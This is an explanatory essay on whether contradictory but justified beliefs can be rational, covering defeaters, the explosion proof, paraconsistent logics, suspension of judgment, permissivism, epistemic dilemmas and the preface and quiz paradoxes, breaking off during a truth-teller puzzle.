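# Contradictory but justified beliefs: whether an agent can rationally hold them, how paraconsistent logic handles them, and when to investigate

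## Belief, justification and the rule that a contradiction implies everything

A person holds contradictory but justified beliefs when she believes a claim, also believes its negation, and has good grounds for each. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can hold such beliefs and whether it could ever be reasonable to keep them. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, ask what such a person ought to believe, while logicians ask what follows from what she has accepted. The problem usually arises when two sources that she has good reason to trust disagree.

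Suppose a technician needs to know whether a valve is shut (the valve case). A calibrated gauge reads "shut", but a trusted colleague reports that the valve is open. "Open" here means "not shut", so a half-open valve counts as open and exactly one of the two sources is right. The technician has no reason to think either source is more reliable than the other.

### Evidence and defeaters

The technician's evidence is whatever she has to go on in judging whether the claim is true: the reading, the report, and what she knows about the past record of the gauge and the colleague. A belief is justified if her total evidence supports it. Evidence that supports a belief may no longer support it once more is added. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm observed that a body of evidence can make a claim evident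 but stop doing so when one more item is added. A rational belief, by contrast, is one that is at least as good to hold as any alternative open to the agent, though some authors equate rational and justified belief.

A defeater is evidence that removes the support other evidence gave. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the epistemologist John Pollock distinguishes two kinds. Someone who has seen many swans, all white, concludes that all swans are white. Then Herbert, an ornithologist, tells her that some are not. His testimony is a rebutting defeater because it supports the opposite conclusion. Next Simon, whom she knows to be reliable, tells her that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's testimony is an undercutting defeater. It gives her a reason to stop relying on Herbert, but no reason to think he is wrong about swans, since an incompetent ornithologist can be right by luck. With Herbert's testimony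 defeated, she can again conclude that all swans are white.

In the valve case, the gauge reading and the colleague's report rebut each other, and neither is stronger. Neither is undercut, as the report would be if the technician learned that her colleague had been looking at a valve on the neighbouring line. His report would then stop supporting "open" without supporting "shut", and she could go back to believing the gauge. Pollock gives an example with the same structure as the actual case. Jones walks into a windowless room and says that it is raining; Smith, who is just as reliable, follows him in and says that it is not. Pollock calls this collective defeat and holds that the listener should believe neither of them. If he is right, neither belief is justified on the total evidence, and "contradictory but justified" describes only what each source would have justified on its own. Anyone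 who defends believing both has to dispute this conclusion.

Pollock recommends suspending judgment, which means considering a question and believing neither answer. This takes more than a lack of belief. A stranger who has never heard of the valve believes neither that it is shut nor that it is open, but she hasn't suspended judgment. Jane Friedman argues in *Suspended Judgment* that the neutrality involved is an attitude in its own right. She also notes that we say someone is agnostic about whether God exists, never agnostic that God exists, which suggests that the object of the attitude may be a question rather than a statement.

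### A contradictory pair, an explicit contradiction, an inconsistent set

Suppose the technician disregards Pollock and believes both sources. She now has a contradictory pair of beliefs, *s* ("the valve is shut") and not *s*, which she holds separately. An explicit contradiction is a single belief that the valve is shut and the valve is not shut. She may never have formed that belief, and might well reject it if someone put it to her.

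A set of beliefs can also be inconsistent even if no two of them contradict each other. Suppose she believes that the valve is shut, that the pipe is dry if the valve is shut, and that the pipe is wet. Any two of these could be true together, but all three could not.

The rule of adjunction permits anyone who accepts *p* and accepts *q* to accept "*p* and *q*". The technician can therefore go from her contradictory pair of beliefs, *s* and not *s*, to the explicit contradiction "*s* and not *s*". This seemingly harmless step takes her from two beliefs, one of which is certainly true, to a single statement that is false whichever way the valve is set.

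Much of the literature does not distinguish between a pair of sentences, one of which negates the other, and the conjunction of the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialetheism* (1998), for instance, uses "contradiction" for both. Other logicians consider the difference very important. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic*, the Canadian school of preservationists regards the pair as bad data that one can still work with, and the conjunction as hopeless.

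### The proof of explosion

In classical logic, the logic that nearly every university course teaches, a contradiction implies every statement. Logicians call this rule explosion, or *ex contradictione quodlibet*. To prove it, let *q* be any statement, such as "the plant is on fire".

1. *s* and not *s* (the premise)
2. *s* (from line 1 by simplification: from "*p* and *q*", infer either part)
3. not *s* (from line 1, again by simplification)
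4. *s* or *q* (from line 2 by addition: from *p*, infer "*p* or *q*")
5. *q* (from lines 3 and 4 by disjunctive syllogism: from "*p* or *q*" and "not *p*", infer *q*)

Someone who starts from the contradictory pair already has lines 2 and 3. The definition of validity gives the same result faster. Classically, an argument is valid if no possible case makes all its premises true and its conclusion false. No case makes both *s* and not *s* true, so no case makes the premises true and *q* false, and the argument is valid.

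The proof is usually named after C. I. Lewis, a twentieth-century American logician, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) credits William of Soissons with finding it in the twelfth century. No one in antiquity seems to have endorsed explosion, and it became orthodox only towards the end of the nineteenth century, with the work of Boole, Frege and Russell. Explosion has never looked much like reasoning. The philosopher Mark Colyvan gives a spoof proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers. Its premise is that the set of all sets that are not members of themselves both is and is not a member of itself, and its conclusion is that the hypothesis is true. This inference is valid in classical logic.

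### The technician's belief base

The technician knows more than what her two sources told her about the valve. Suppose she has accepted five statements:

- *s*: the valve is shut
- not *s*: the valve is not shut
- *r*: the pump is running
- not *s* or *d*: if the valve is shut, the pipe is dry
- not *r* or *e*: if the pump is running, the power is on

A finite list like this, before anyone draws consequences from it, is called a belief base. The last two entries are disjunctions because classical logicians read "if *p* then *q*" as "not *p* or *q*". A sensible person would conclude that the power is on, since nobody has questioned the pump. She would be less sure about the pipe, because *d* depends on the disputed claim.

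Classical logic yields *e* from *r* and "not *r* or *e*", but it also yields not *e*. From *s*, addition gives "*s* or not *e*"; from that and not *s*, disjunctive syllogism gives not *e*. The same two steps prove that the pump is not running, that the pipe is dry, that the pipe is wet and that the plant is on fire. Every statement follows, and so does its negation. If the technician replaced *r* with "not *r*", the classical consequences would be the same, so what she knows about the pump makes no difference to them. She can learn nothing from the list by working out what it implies. In practice no technician would start evacuating the plant, and whether a rule of implication tells anyone what to believe is a separate question.

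### Which step to give up

A logic is paraconsistent if explosion fails in it, that is, if there are statements *p* and *q* such that *p* and not *p* together do not imply *q*. Removing explosion from the list of rules is not enough, because it can still be derived from the other rules, so a paraconsistent logic must also reject at least one step of that proof. The main schools all keep simplification and addition. Addition is the step that introduces *q*, but "*s* or *q*" is a weaker claim than *s*. The schools disagree about adjunction and disjunctive syllogism.

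In 1948 the Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski gave up adjunction. His discussive logic treats a body of information as a discussion among people who are each consistent but disagree with one another. A statement holds in the discussion if at least one participant holds it. If one participant holds *s* and another holds not *s*, both statements hold, but "*s* and not *s*" does not, because no participant holds it. An explicit contradiction would still imply everything, but without adjunction, *s* and not *s* do not imply one.

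This is enough to block the proof, even though lines 2 to 5 never use adjunction, because disjunctive syllogism needs two premises at once. The participant who trusts the gauge accepts "*s* or *q*" and the one who trusts the colleague accepts not *s*, so no single participant can infer *q*. Jaśkowski therefore refuses to pool premises in general. As a result, if each entry in the technician's base comes from a different participant, even *e* is lost, because *r* and "not *r* or *e*" may belong to different people. He repaired this by defining a special conditional, roughly "if some participant states that *p*, then *q*", which allows the inference.

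In 1970 Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed combining premises as far as consistency allows. On their definition, a statement follows if it follows classically from at least one of the largest consistent parts of the base. The technician's base has two such parts, one without *s* and one without not *s*. Both imply *e*, and the part that contains *s* also implies *d*, so *e* and *d* both follow. The claim about the fire does not. The preservationists apply a stricter test. They divide the base into the smallest possible number of consistent cells, here two, and accept a statement only if every such division has a cell that implies it. On that test *d* fails, but so does *e*, since one permissible division puts *r* in one cell and "not *r* or *e*" in the other.

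Most of the remaining schools keep adjunction and reject disjunctive syllogism, at line 5. Relevant logicians, beginning with Alan Anderson and Nuel Belnap in Pittsburgh, require the premises of a valid argument to have something to do with its conclusion, which *s* and not *s* plainly don't when the conclusion is about a fire. Others add a third truth value, "both true and false". Give *s* that value and let *q* be false only. Then not *s* is at least true, "*s* or *q*" is at least true, and *q* is not true at all, so the inference fails. (Four-valued logic adds a further value, for statements that are neither.)

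Without disjunctive syllogism, the technician cannot infer from the running pump that the power is on, because her conditionals are disjunctions. Two schools therefore restrict the rule instead of dropping it. Newton da Costa in Brazil, and the logicians who extended his work into the "logics of formal inconsistency", added a way to mark a statement as consistent. Disjunctive syllogism works as usual for marked statements. If the technician marks *r* and leaves *s* unmarked, she can infer *e* but not *d*. In the adaptive logics of Diderik Batens, in Ghent, she needs no marks. She treats every statement as consistent until she finds a contradiction, so she infers both *d* and *e*, then withdraws *d* once she notices that both *s* and not *s* are on her list. This seems closest to what a careful person would do, although it is odd that a conclusion can lapse partway through a proof when no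 new information has come in.

### Paraconsistency and dialetheism

None of this requires anyone to think that the valve is both shut and not shut. A logic is paraconsistent if it blocks the inference from a contradiction to every other statement. Dialetheism is the view that some contradictions are true. Its defenders, most famously Graham Priest, usually argue from sentences such as "This sentence is not true", which seems to be true if it isn't and not true if it is. Dialetheists need a paraconsistent logic, since otherwise their true contradictions would make everything true, but someone can use a paraconsistent logic without accepting dialetheism.

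The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dialetheism sets out four degrees of commitment distinguished by Jc Beall and Greg Restall. The first is merely to reject explosion. The second adds that some inconsistent theories are worth having and don't imply everything. Niels Bohr's model of the atom is a plausible example, because its electrons orbit without radiating energy although Maxwell's equations, also part of the theory, require them to radiate. Physicists did not infer arbitrary conclusions from this inconsistency. The third degree is to hold that some inconsistent theory is possibly true, and the fourth, which dialetheists accept, is that one actually is.

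Most people who work on paraconsistent logic accept only the lower degrees. Walter Carnielli and Abilio Rodrigues explicitly reject dialetheism and interpret their logic as a treatment of conflicts in evidence or belief, not in the facts. Priest has raised the worry that accepting the lower degrees leads to accepting the highest. The valve case gives no reason to make that move, since the valve has one position and either the gauge or the colleague is wrong about it.

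## Two good sources that disagree: believe both, one or neither

The technician can believe the gauge, believe her colleague, believe both, or suspend judgment, as Pollock recommends. In *Remarks on the Epistemic Interpretation of Paraconsistent Logic*, Lo Guercio and Szmuc (2018) defend Pollock's answer at length against Carnielli and Rodrigues, whose logic of evidence lets someone accept both a claim and its negation when she has evidence for each. Lo Guercio and Szmuc assume that evidence alone settles what it is rational to believe, and they use "rational" and "justified" interchangeably.

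### The argument for suspending judgment

1. Evidence for a claim is also evidence against its negation.
2. Taken as a whole, the evidence favours the claim, favours its negation, or favours neither because the two sides are equally strong.
3. If it favours one side, it supports believing that side only.
4. If the two sides are equally strong, each defeats the other, and the whole supports neither belief.
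5. A belief is rational only if the whole of the evidence supports it.

It follows that believing both sides is never rational, and that when the sides are equally strong the technician should believe neither.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute. The probabilities of "shut" and "open" add up to 1, so a reading that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. Carnielli and Rodrigues accept this premise. Premise 5 also has wide support. Lo Guercio and Szmuc point out that many internalists and many externalists agree that a belief isn't justified if the believer has a defeater for it. Internalists think that justification depends on what is available from the believer's own point of view, while externalists think it can depend on facts she may know nothing about, such as how reliable her eyesight is.

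The gauge reading and the colleague's report defeat each other, so neither belief is justified. Pollock calls this collective defeat. Premise 4 can seem circular, because it lets the report defeat the gauge reading even though the gauge reading has already defeated the report. Herbert's testimony about the swans, by comparison, stopped counting once Simon had discredited him. But nothing challenged Simon's word, whereas the gauge reading and the report challenge each other. To restore the gauge reading, the technician would have to treat the report as the defeated one, and she could just as well do the reverse.

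Lo Guercio and Szmuc add a second argument, based on what belief is for. We want to believe truths and avoid believing falsehoods. When the evidence is balanced, the technician has no good way to reach the truth about the valve, but she can at least avoid error by suspending judgment. If she believes both sources, she is certain to believe something false, and Lo Guercio and Szmuc see no benefit to her in return.

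This conclusion is hasty, because she is also certain to believe something true. Suppose a true belief is worth *t* and a false one is worth −*f*. Believing both sources then yields *t* − *f*, whichever way the valve is set. Believing only one yields (*t* − *f*)/2 on average, if they are equally likely to be right, and suspending belief yields 0. Suspending is best only if *f* is greater than *t*, meaning an error is worse than a true belief is good. If *t* is greater, believing both is best.

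The argument therefore needs the reasonable assumption that avoiding a false belief matters more than gaining a true one. Someone with the opposite priority would have to believe, before every coin toss, both that the coin will land heads and that it won't. She also couldn't use her true belief, because she couldn't tell which of the two it was.

### Working out the odds

Premises 2 and 3 are easier to test with numbers. Suppose the technician thinks "shut" and "open" equally likely before consulting anyone. Suppose also that the gauge and the colleague are each right 95% of the time, whichever way the valve is set. Finally, suppose their errors are independent, so that, for either valve position, an error by one doesn't change the chance of an error by the other.

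Under Bayes's rule, the agent then multiplies the prior odds that the valve is shut by a ratio for each source. The ratio is the chance of getting that report if the valve is shut, divided by the chance of getting it if the valve is open.

odds of "shut" = 1 × (0.95 / 0.05) × (0.05 / 0.95) = 1

Odds of 1 to 1 are a probability of 0.5. The two ratios cancel, as premise 4 suggests. They would not cancel if the gauge were 99% reliable and the colleague still 95%.

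odds of "shut" = 1 × (0.99 / 0.01) × (0.05 / 0.95) = 99 / 19

The probability that the valve is shut is now 99/118, or about 0.84. The evidence favours the gauge, so premise 3 implies that the technician should believe it, but it's not obvious that she should. Her chance of being wrong in believing the gauge was 1 in 100 before her colleague spoke, and is now about 1 in 6. If belief requires a probability of at least 0.9, say, she should suspend judgment here too, even though the evidence isn't balanced. Premise 3 is better read as saying that evidence favouring one side supports believing at most that side. On this reading, the case against believing both sources still holds, and the case for suspending judgment also applies to some conflicts where the evidence isn't evenly balanced.

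Premise 2 assumes that she can compare the strength of the two sources, but often she can't do this precisely. If she knows only that her colleague's reliability is somewhere between 90% and 99%, and the gauge's is 95%, the probability of "shut" could be anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.68. She can't say that either source is stronger, or that they are equal. Suspending judgment still looks right, but the argument needs a fourth case to cover this situation.

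Two equally good sources can disagree without leaving the total evidence balanced. If past records show that the valve is shut nine days out of ten, the prior odds are 9 to 1. The two 95% reports cancel as before, and the probability of "shut" goes back to 0.9. The technician may then have good reason to agree with the gauge, but that reason comes entirely from the past records.

### The same number from conflict and from ignorance

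A stranger who has consulted neither source and thinks "shut" and "open" equally likely also assigns "shut" a probability of 0.5. That number alone doesn't distinguish the stranger from the technician, who knows that either the gauge or her colleague is wrong. Two independent sources that are each 95% reliable disagree only 9.5% of the time. Their disagreement raises the probability that the gauge is wrong from 5% to 50%, which gives her a reason to check it that the stranger lacks.

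Schultheis (2018) argues in her MIT doctoral dissertation, *Belief and Evidence*, that conflict also affects what it is rational to believe, and that the leading probabilistic theories of belief don't account for this. In her main example, a woman's friend needs a kidney, and three possible donors report their blood types. Adam and Arnie say they are type A, and Ollie says he is type O. People are usually right about their blood type, so she believes all three. A test that never errs then shows that Arnie and Ollie have the same type, but not which type. One of them must be wrong, and she can't tell which, but she has no reason to doubt Adam. Finally, the test shows that Adam and Ollie have the same type.

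All three now have the same type, two of them having said A and one O. Schultheis thinks it would be wrong to go on believing that Adam is type A, because that would mean concluding that Ollie was the one who made the mistake. Yet the probability hasn't changed. Assume that A and O are the only types and equally common, and that each report is 90% reliable. After the first test Ollie is as likely to be A as O. The probability that Adam is A, given that he matches Ollie, is

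(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9,

which is what it was before. If a belief is rational whenever its probability exceeds some threshold, and 0.9 was enough earlier, it is still enough.

If Ollie and Arnie had said nothing and the test had shown only that Adam and Ollie match, the probability that Adam is type A would again be 0.9. But here it seems fine to keep believing Adam and to conclude that Ollie is type A too. Schultheis calls the person with no information about Ollie indifferent and the person with conflicting information ambivalent, though the probability is 0.5 for both.

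The valve case has the same structure if the technician finds that a second gauge, also 95% reliable and independent of the other sources, reads "shut" too.

| What the technician has to go on | Probability that the valve is shut |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 |
| One gauge reading "shut" | 0.95 |
| One gauge reading "shut", a colleague reporting "open" | 0.5 |
| Two gauges reading "shut", a colleague reporting "open" | 0.95 |

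By Schultheis's reasoning, she may believe that the valve is shut in the second situation but not in the fourth.

Schultheis argues that two more elaborate theories don't fix the problem. The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb requires that the probability of a believed claim stay above the threshold whenever the believer learns something consistent with her other beliefs. But the probability for Adam stays where it was, so this requirement doesn't help. Leitgeb also allows the threshold to move, so he could raise it when the last test result comes in. The believer would then have to give up every other belief that was no more probable, such as her belief that an unrelated friend had a flu shot two years ago.

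The other theory represents a person's opinions by a set of probability functions instead of one, and allows belief only if every function in the set puts the claim above the threshold. On some of these functions, Ollie's report may be more likely to be right than Arnie's. If one function gives Ollie's report a 95% chance of being right and the other two reports 90%, its probability for Adam drops to 0.81 after the last test, so the theory correctly implies that she should give up the belief. But if she is certain that Arnie's report is very slightly more reliable than Ollie's, the probability for Adam rises on every function, and the theory implies that she should keep the belief. Schultheis thinks such a small difference in reliability shouldn't restore it.

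Probability does handle some conflicts well. Suppose one doctor says a scan shows a fractured ankle, and then two more look at the same scan and disagree with each other. Their opinions cancel, but their disagreement suggests that the scan is hard to read, so the patient should trust the first doctor less, and the probability of a fracture falls. The kidney case is different because a mistake about Ollie's or Arnie's blood type is no evidence of how well Adam knows his own.

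The argument depends on a judgment about the example's last stage that not everyone will share. Engineers fit three sensors to critical equipment so that two can outvote one, and it would be odd to tell an operator that she may not believe the majority. Schultheis could reply that the operator only needs to act on the majority reading, not believe it. A probabilistic theory could also consider more than one probability. The technician is certain in the fourth row of the table that at least one source has erred, but not in the second, so the two rows differ in that probability. Schultheis doesn't claim to have ruled out a theory that uses such differences, only that it would be much messier than the existing ones. If she is right about the example, conflict can make it rational to suspend belief even when the probabilities are lopsided.

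### Picking a side, or picking both

Whether the technician can rationally pick one source and believe it depends partly on how many attitudes the evidence makes rational. According to the uniqueness thesis, a body of evidence allows only one rational attitude to any given claim, whether belief, disbelief or suspension of judgment. Permissivists think that it sometimes allows more than one. The philosopher Roger White gave the name "extreme permissivism" to the view that the same evidence can make it rational either to believe a claim or to believe its negation.

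White objects that the choice would be arbitrary, and Lo Guercio and Szmuc adapt his argument. Suppose the evidence permits believing either "shut" or "open", and the technician knows this. If she believes "shut", she knows that believing "open" would have been just as rational. The evidence therefore didn't settle which of the two she believes, so she might as well have flipped a coin, which isn't a way to find out whether the valve is shut.

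*On "Epistemic Permissiveness"* reconstructs White's arguments and rejects them. *Extreme Permissivism Revisited* argues the central ones assume that evidence supports the same claims for everyone, which many permissivists deny. Schultheis, who is not one of them, illustrates their view with two jurors who have the same evidence. Matt prefers simple hypotheses and thinks the defendant is innocent, while Abby prefers hypotheses that explain more and thinks he is guilty. A permissivist can say that both are rational and that neither chose arbitrarily, because each applied a reasonable standard.

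She replies that permissivists can't say where the range of permitted opinions ends. Suppose the evidence allows any degree of confidence in guilt from 0.3 to 0.7. Matt can't locate the limits exactly, so he can't be sure that a confidence of 0.3 is permitted, though he can be sure that 0.5 is. It isn't rational to hold an opinion that might not be permitted when one that certainly is permitted is available, so 0.3 isn't permitted, and the same reasoning applies to the edge of any other range. The argument doesn't work against someone who permits every consistent set of starting probabilities, because that view has no limits to be unsure about, but few people are that permissive.

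The technician doesn't need to wait for this dispute to be settled. Moderate permissivists say that different standards can lead to different beliefs. But the technician has one set of standards, and the two sources are equally good by those standards, so the moderate view gives her no basis for picking one.

A referee suggested to Lo Guercio and Szmuc that an agent could avoid an arbitrary choice between the sources by believing both, which treats them alike. They first reply that Carnielli and Rodrigues must still say that the agent could rationally believe just one, so the charge of arbitrariness still applies to their view. This reply works only against that view, since someone else could hold that believing both is rational and believing just one is not.

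Their second answer is that balanced evidence requires suspending belief anyway, which also treats the two sources alike. Even-handedness rules out picking a side, but it gives no reason to prefer believing both to believing neither. The earlier points about mutual defeat and the consequences of error favour believing neither. Lo Guercio and Szmuc allow that a scientist might provisionally accept both because of what she could learn later, but they don't think her present evidence supports doing so.

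### When every option seems wrong

Some epistemologists think that sometimes no option is safe, not even suspending judgment. Hughes (2017) argues in *Dilemmic Epistemology* that a person can face conflicting epistemic requirements, so that whatever she does is epistemically wrong. His later survey of the debate, *Epistemic Dilemmas*, describes the paradigm case as one where the norms prohibit every option and no option is better than the others.

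In *Embracing Epistemic Dilemmas*, Christensen (2021) uses the word "dilemma" more loosely. In his main example, Aisha is flying a small, unpressurised plane. She rationally accepts two claims about who was born in May and correctly works out that a third follows from them. Then she notices that she is high enough for hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that ruins this kind of reasoning while leaving people feeling clear-headed. Her co-pilot, an expert logician wearing an oxygen mask, tells her that the third claim doesn't follow. If she stays confident in it, she ignores strong evidence that her reasoning is unreliable, but if she loses confidence, she doubts something that does follow from claims she is sure of.

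Christensen thinks that losing confidence is clearly the better choice. But he says that even the best response falls short of one of the standards that make beliefs rational. He calls this shortfall a "residue", a term he takes from the moral philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse. Hughes goes further, though he discusses a different conflict. In his example, thieves steal what they have every reason to think is a Brueghel, but the police have swapped it for a replica. Rationality requires the thieves to believe that they have a Brueghel, but a rule against believing what one doesn't know forbids it. Hughes thinks that both rules have authority and that neither takes priority. Christensen sets such cases aside, because a false belief based on excellent evidence doesn't reflect badly on the believer.

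One objection is that a theory which forbids everything gives no guidance. Christensen answers that there can still be a best option, and that a theory of rationality doesn't have to give guidance anyway. The philosopher Declan Smithies objects that satisfying all the requirements of rationality could have no value if nobody could possibly do it. Christensen replies that an efficient car is better than an inefficient one even though perfect efficiency is impossible. He also assesses Aisha's beliefs without blaming her for them, so marking her down needn't be unfair even though no one could have done better.

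Others think the conflict is only apparent. *Epistemic Oughts and Epistemic Dilemmas* defends a modest scepticism about whether such dilemmas are possible. *Epistemic Dilemmas, Epistemic Quasi-Dilemmas, and Quasi-Epistemic Dilemmas* goes further and denies that anyone ever has an epistemic duty to take a particular attitude to a particular claim, so such duties can't conflict. A serious drawback of this view is that a technician who looked at a working gauge, had no reason to doubt it and still formed no opinion about the valve would be breaking no such duty.

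Knoks (2021), in *Misleading Higher-Order Evidence, Conflicting Ideals, and Defeasible Logic*, keeps the conflicting requirements but denies that they produce a dilemma. Suppose someone has carelessly promised each of two twins a private dinner and can't dine with both. Knoks's logic finds the largest groups of demands on her that she could satisfy together, much as Rescher and Manor look for the largest consistent parts of a set of premises. She ought to do something, all things considered, only if it follows from every such group. One group includes dinner with the first twin, and the other includes dinner with the second. She therefore isn't obligated to dine with either twin in particular, but she ought to dine with one of them. If she does, she does everything she ought to do, even though she breaks a promise. Knoks treats the requirements of rationality the same way, as ideals that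 can give way to one another, and allows some to weigh more than others when the details of a case call for it. Someone in a situation like Aisha's can then be fully rational even though she falls short of an ideal.

If applied carelessly to the valve case, this logic gives the strange result that the technician may not suspend judgment. Suppose that, ideally, she should believe the gauge, believe her colleague, and not believe both. She can satisfy any two of these demands but not all three. Every pair includes believing at least one source, so she ought to believe at least one. Knoks avoids this result because the requirement to follow the evidence applies only to what the total evidence supports. Balanced evidence supports neither belief, so the first two demands never arise.

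The valve case would be a dilemma only if the technician had a duty to believe a good source even after an equally good one had contradicted it. Hughes lists situations in which the evidence seems to rule out suspending judgment as well as belief and disbelief, but an even split between two sources isn't an obvious reason against suspending. Aisha's case doesn't support such a duty either. Her premises still imply her conclusion after the warning about hypoxia, so if she doubts it, she ignores something her evidence supports. But once the colleague has contradicted the gauge, its reading no longer makes it likely that the valve is shut, so the technician can suspend judgment without ignoring anything her evidence supports.

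## Large sets of beliefs known to contain an error

The technician loses very little by suspending judgment about one valve. But suppose she has a hundred well-supported beliefs and learns that one of them is false, without learning which. If she keeps all hundred and also believes what she has just learned, she knowingly holds inconsistent beliefs. If she suspends judgment on every belief that might be the false one, she gives up ninety-nine true beliefs to get rid of it. Many epistemologists think she may keep them all. If they are right, rational beliefs needn't be consistent, and the fact that the gauge and the colleague can't both be right isn't enough to show that she shouldn't believe both.

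### The preface, the lottery and the quiz

The logician David Makinson published the most famous example in 1965. An author has carefully checked every claim in her book and believes each of them. She also knows that books as long as hers have always turned out to contain mistakes, so she says in the preface that this one does too. Her belief that the book contains a mistake and her beliefs in its individual claims cannot all be true.

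Suppose the book makes 100 claims, each 99% probable and independent of the others. The probability that all of them are true is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

So the book probably contains an error, even though each claim in it is nearly certain. A probability of 0.63 is a rather weak basis for believing outright that there is an error, but the probability rises with the number of claims. With 459 claims it passes 0.99, and the preface's statement that the book contains an error is then as probable as any claim in the text.

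In 1961, the American philosopher Henry Kyburg described a lottery. Suppose one of 100 tickets has won a fair draw and nobody has announced the result. Each ticket has a 99% chance of having lost. If that is enough for belief, a ticket holder can believe of each ticket that it lost and also believe that one of them won. Kyburg thought that refusing to believe on such odds leads to scepticism, because the statistical hypotheses that everyone accepts also have some chance of being false.

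In a more recent example, from *What is rational belief?*, Dutant and Littlejohn (2023) imagine someone who answers quiz questions on unrelated subjects she knows well and is confident of every answer. The quizmaster then tells her that she knew all the answers except one. Smith (2024), in *Is it ever rational to hold inconsistent beliefs?*, retells the story with 100 questions and a contestant called Anita. Her answers include that Sacramento is the capital of California and that the House of Lancaster fought the House of York in the Wars of the Roses. The quizmaster tells her that exactly one of her answers is wrong, and she has no doubt that this is true. She now has 101 beliefs that can't all be true: her 100 answers and the belief that exactly one of them is wrong.

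The lottery is the least convincing of these examples. Ryan, in *The epistemic virtues of consistency*, argues that the ticket holder isn't justified in believing of any ticket that it lost, so she never acquires the inconsistent beliefs. Littlejohn (2023), in *Are there counterexamples to the consistency principle?*, supports her with a comparison. In one version, Aunt Agnes writes in a letter that she saw Uncle Vic attack a prison guard. In the other, we know only that Vic was in the prison yard and that all but one of the prisoners there joined the attack. If the yard was crowded enough, Vic's guilt is more probable given the numbers than given the letter. Yet it seems reasonable to blame him because of the letter and unreasonable to do so because of the numbers. Littlejohn infers that the kind of belief that supports blame or grief requires more than a high probability. The ticket holder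 has only numbers to go on, whereas the author has done her research and Anita knows her subjects.

### The case for keeping every belief

Richard Foley argued in 1979 that justified beliefs can be inconsistent. *Coherentism and Justified Inconsistent Beliefs* sets out a general version of the argument that doesn't need a book or a quiz. If we do our best, all our ordinary beliefs might be justified. But we know that we make mistakes, so we are also justified in believing that some of them are false. Anyone who reflects on her own fallibility therefore has an inconsistent set of justified beliefs. In *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004), David Christensen likewise thinks that the author of the preface can be rational.

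Ryan accepts part of this. In her dissertation, *Rational Belief in the Impossible* (1991), she argued that a person can rationally believe an inconsistent set of statements, but not one she knows to be inconsistent. On this view, beliefs with unnoticed inconsistencies can be rational, but the author's and Anita's are not.

Littlejohn argues that knowing about the inconsistency makes no difference. Suppose someone receives a hundred letters from different relatives, each reporting a different death. She trusts the writers equally and is 95% confident of each report, so she should expect about five to be false. Nobody thinks she must stop believing the reports for that reason, since on the same principle hardly anyone could have a large number of beliefs. If a reliable source then tells her that exactly one letter is mistaken, her confidence in each report should rise to 99%. A defender of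 consistency has to say that she could rationally believe the letters when she expected five errors, but not once she knows there is only one.

Dutant and Littlejohn make a similar argument about preferences. Suppose you and nine friends each answer 200 questions, and you learn that nine of you made ten mistakes each and the tenth made none. You don't know who the tenth is, so you should expect nine errors among your own answers. You would probably still rather keep believing your answers than give up all 200. You would also rather know that you had made exactly one mistake than expect nine. So you would rather keep your answers, knowing that exactly one is wrong, than give them all up.

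Smith had earlier defended consistency with a legal example, which Littlejohn discusses. During a riot, 100 people carry televisions out of a shop, and the till shows that only one of them paid. If this statistical evidence were enough to convict any one of them, it would be enough to convict them all. Smith thinks that convicting all 100 would amount to deliberately convicting an innocent person. The parallel objection to Anita is that she deliberately believes a falsehood by keeping all her answers.

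Littlejohn replies that knowing that some belief is false is very different from knowing that a particular belief is false. He thinks we should assess beliefs one at a time. The recipient can say of each letter that it almost certainly gives her knowledge and carries only a small risk of error. An error somewhere in the pile matters only because it changes those odds, and in this case it improves them.

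### A belief that outlasts its justification

Smith isn't persuaded by the preface. An author can be modest by writing that her book may contain errors, or that it probably does. Writing that it *does* contain errors is a stronger claim. Smith asks us to imagine a reviewer who claims that someone else's book contains errors just because it is long and ambitious. We would expect the reviewer to identify one. The author has even better evidence for what she wrote than the reviewer has, so it is hard to see why she would be allowed to believe that some of it is false if the reviewer isn't.

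This comparison is less decisive than it looks. As Smith acknowledges, a reviewer who announces that a book contains errors gives readers the impression that he has found some, but a belief he keeps to himself gives no such impression. Smith's better objection is to the obvious defence of the author, that an error is highly probable. This defence works only if high probability is enough for belief, which is one of the questions the example was supposed to help settle.

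The quiz avoids the problem because the quizmaster has told Anita that one of her answers is wrong. She could give up all these beliefs, but that seems an overreaction. She could drop a few, but she would have to choose them more or less at random, since she can't compare the evidence for a hundred answers on the spot. Smith agrees with Dutant and Littlejohn that keeping them all is at least as good as either alternative, so he accepts that she can rationally hold beliefs she knows to be inconsistent.

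This is awkward for Smith, because his "normic" theory of justification requires justified beliefs to be consistent. On this theory, a person has justification for believing a claim if it is true in all the most normal situations in which she has her evidence. Claims that are all true in the same possible situation can't be inconsistent. So some of Anita's beliefs must have lost their justification when the quizmaster spoke, and Smith needs to say which.

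His answer is the principle of differential defeat. Suppose someone has justification for every claim on a list and then learns only that at least one of them is false. According to the principle, she loses justification only for the claims that were least justified.

The quizmaster said more specifically that *exactly* one answer is wrong, so Smith applies the principle to a different list. If Anita is justified in believing that Sacramento is the capital of California, she is also justified in believing that this isn't her only wrong answer, because a right answer can't be the only wrong one. The same reasoning gives her a hundred claims of the form "answer *k* is not the only wrong one". The quizmaster has told her that one of these claims is false, and she loses justification for whichever had the least. If that is the claim about answer 40, she also loses justification for answer 40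 itself, because a justified belief in that answer would still justify the claim.

The change of list matters when some answers are likely to be right or wrong together. Suppose answers 6 and 23 were among her weakest, but she got both from the same source, and if either is wrong, the other almost certainly is too. Then neither is likely to be the *only* mistake, so both keep their justification, even though some answers with better evidence may lose theirs. If all hundred answers are independent and equally well supported, they tie for last place and she loses justification for every one.

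That last result looks absurd if a person must give up a belief as soon as it loses its justification. Smith uses a variant of a familiar puzzle to argue that this isn't required. Anita knows that one of two men always tells the truth and the other always lies. A reliable friend has told her that the man on the right is the truth-teller, and she believes it. Then someone asks the man on the right what the other man would say if asked, "Are you the truth-teller?" The man on the right answers, "No."

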